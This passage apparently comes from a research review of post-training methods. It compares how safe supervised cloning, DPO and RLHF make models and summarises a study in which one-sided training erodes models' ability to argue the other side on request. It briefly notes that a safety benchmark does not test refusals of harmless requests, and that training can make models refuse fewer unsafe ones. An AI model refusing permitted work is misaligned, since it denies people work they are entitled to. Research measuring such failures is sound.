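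Reinforcement learning used the same prompts as STAR-1 but got feedback from a separate reward model, so its lead may come from that extra information rather than the algorithm. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe and does not test whether a model refuses harmless requests. The two R2D-R1 rows come closer to isolating the training method because they share a dataset. In those rows, the preference method was at least as safe as cloning on both models and reduced mathematical performance less. This agrees with Janiak and colleagues' finding that DPO and PPO both made a model much safer than supervised fine-tuning did. However, preference training can also make models less safe, as when likelihood displacement caused two chat models to refuse fewer unsafe requests.

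### Models that cannot take the other side

Training a model to favour one point of view can also make it worse at expressing others on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, using supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

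Under all three methods, the models came to mostly take the trained side in their ordinary answers. They also became steadily worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to, including on topics outside the training data. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this decline worse. The decline appeared later in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones.

Most of these failures happened because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the view described in the prompt, not because they refused. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had lost nearly all of this ability and briefly fine-tuned them on questions that asked only which answer expressed which view. Their ability to follow instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and they largely kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt were worded similarly, so some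 of the recovery may have come from practice with the format.

The experiment does not show which method does the most harm, because the amounts of training are not comparable. Its one-sided data would also push any of the methods in the same direction. Data from people who disagree should show a clearer difference between them. If 55% of demonstrations take one side, an accurate clone will take that side 55% of the time. But if 55% of raters prefer that side, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 0.2. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that takes each side equally often, the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective takes the majority's side 88% of the time.

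Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to keep the mix of viewpoints close to a target the developer sets. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this moved the mix on one cultural value closer to its target while training still pushed the model towards one side of a different cultural value.
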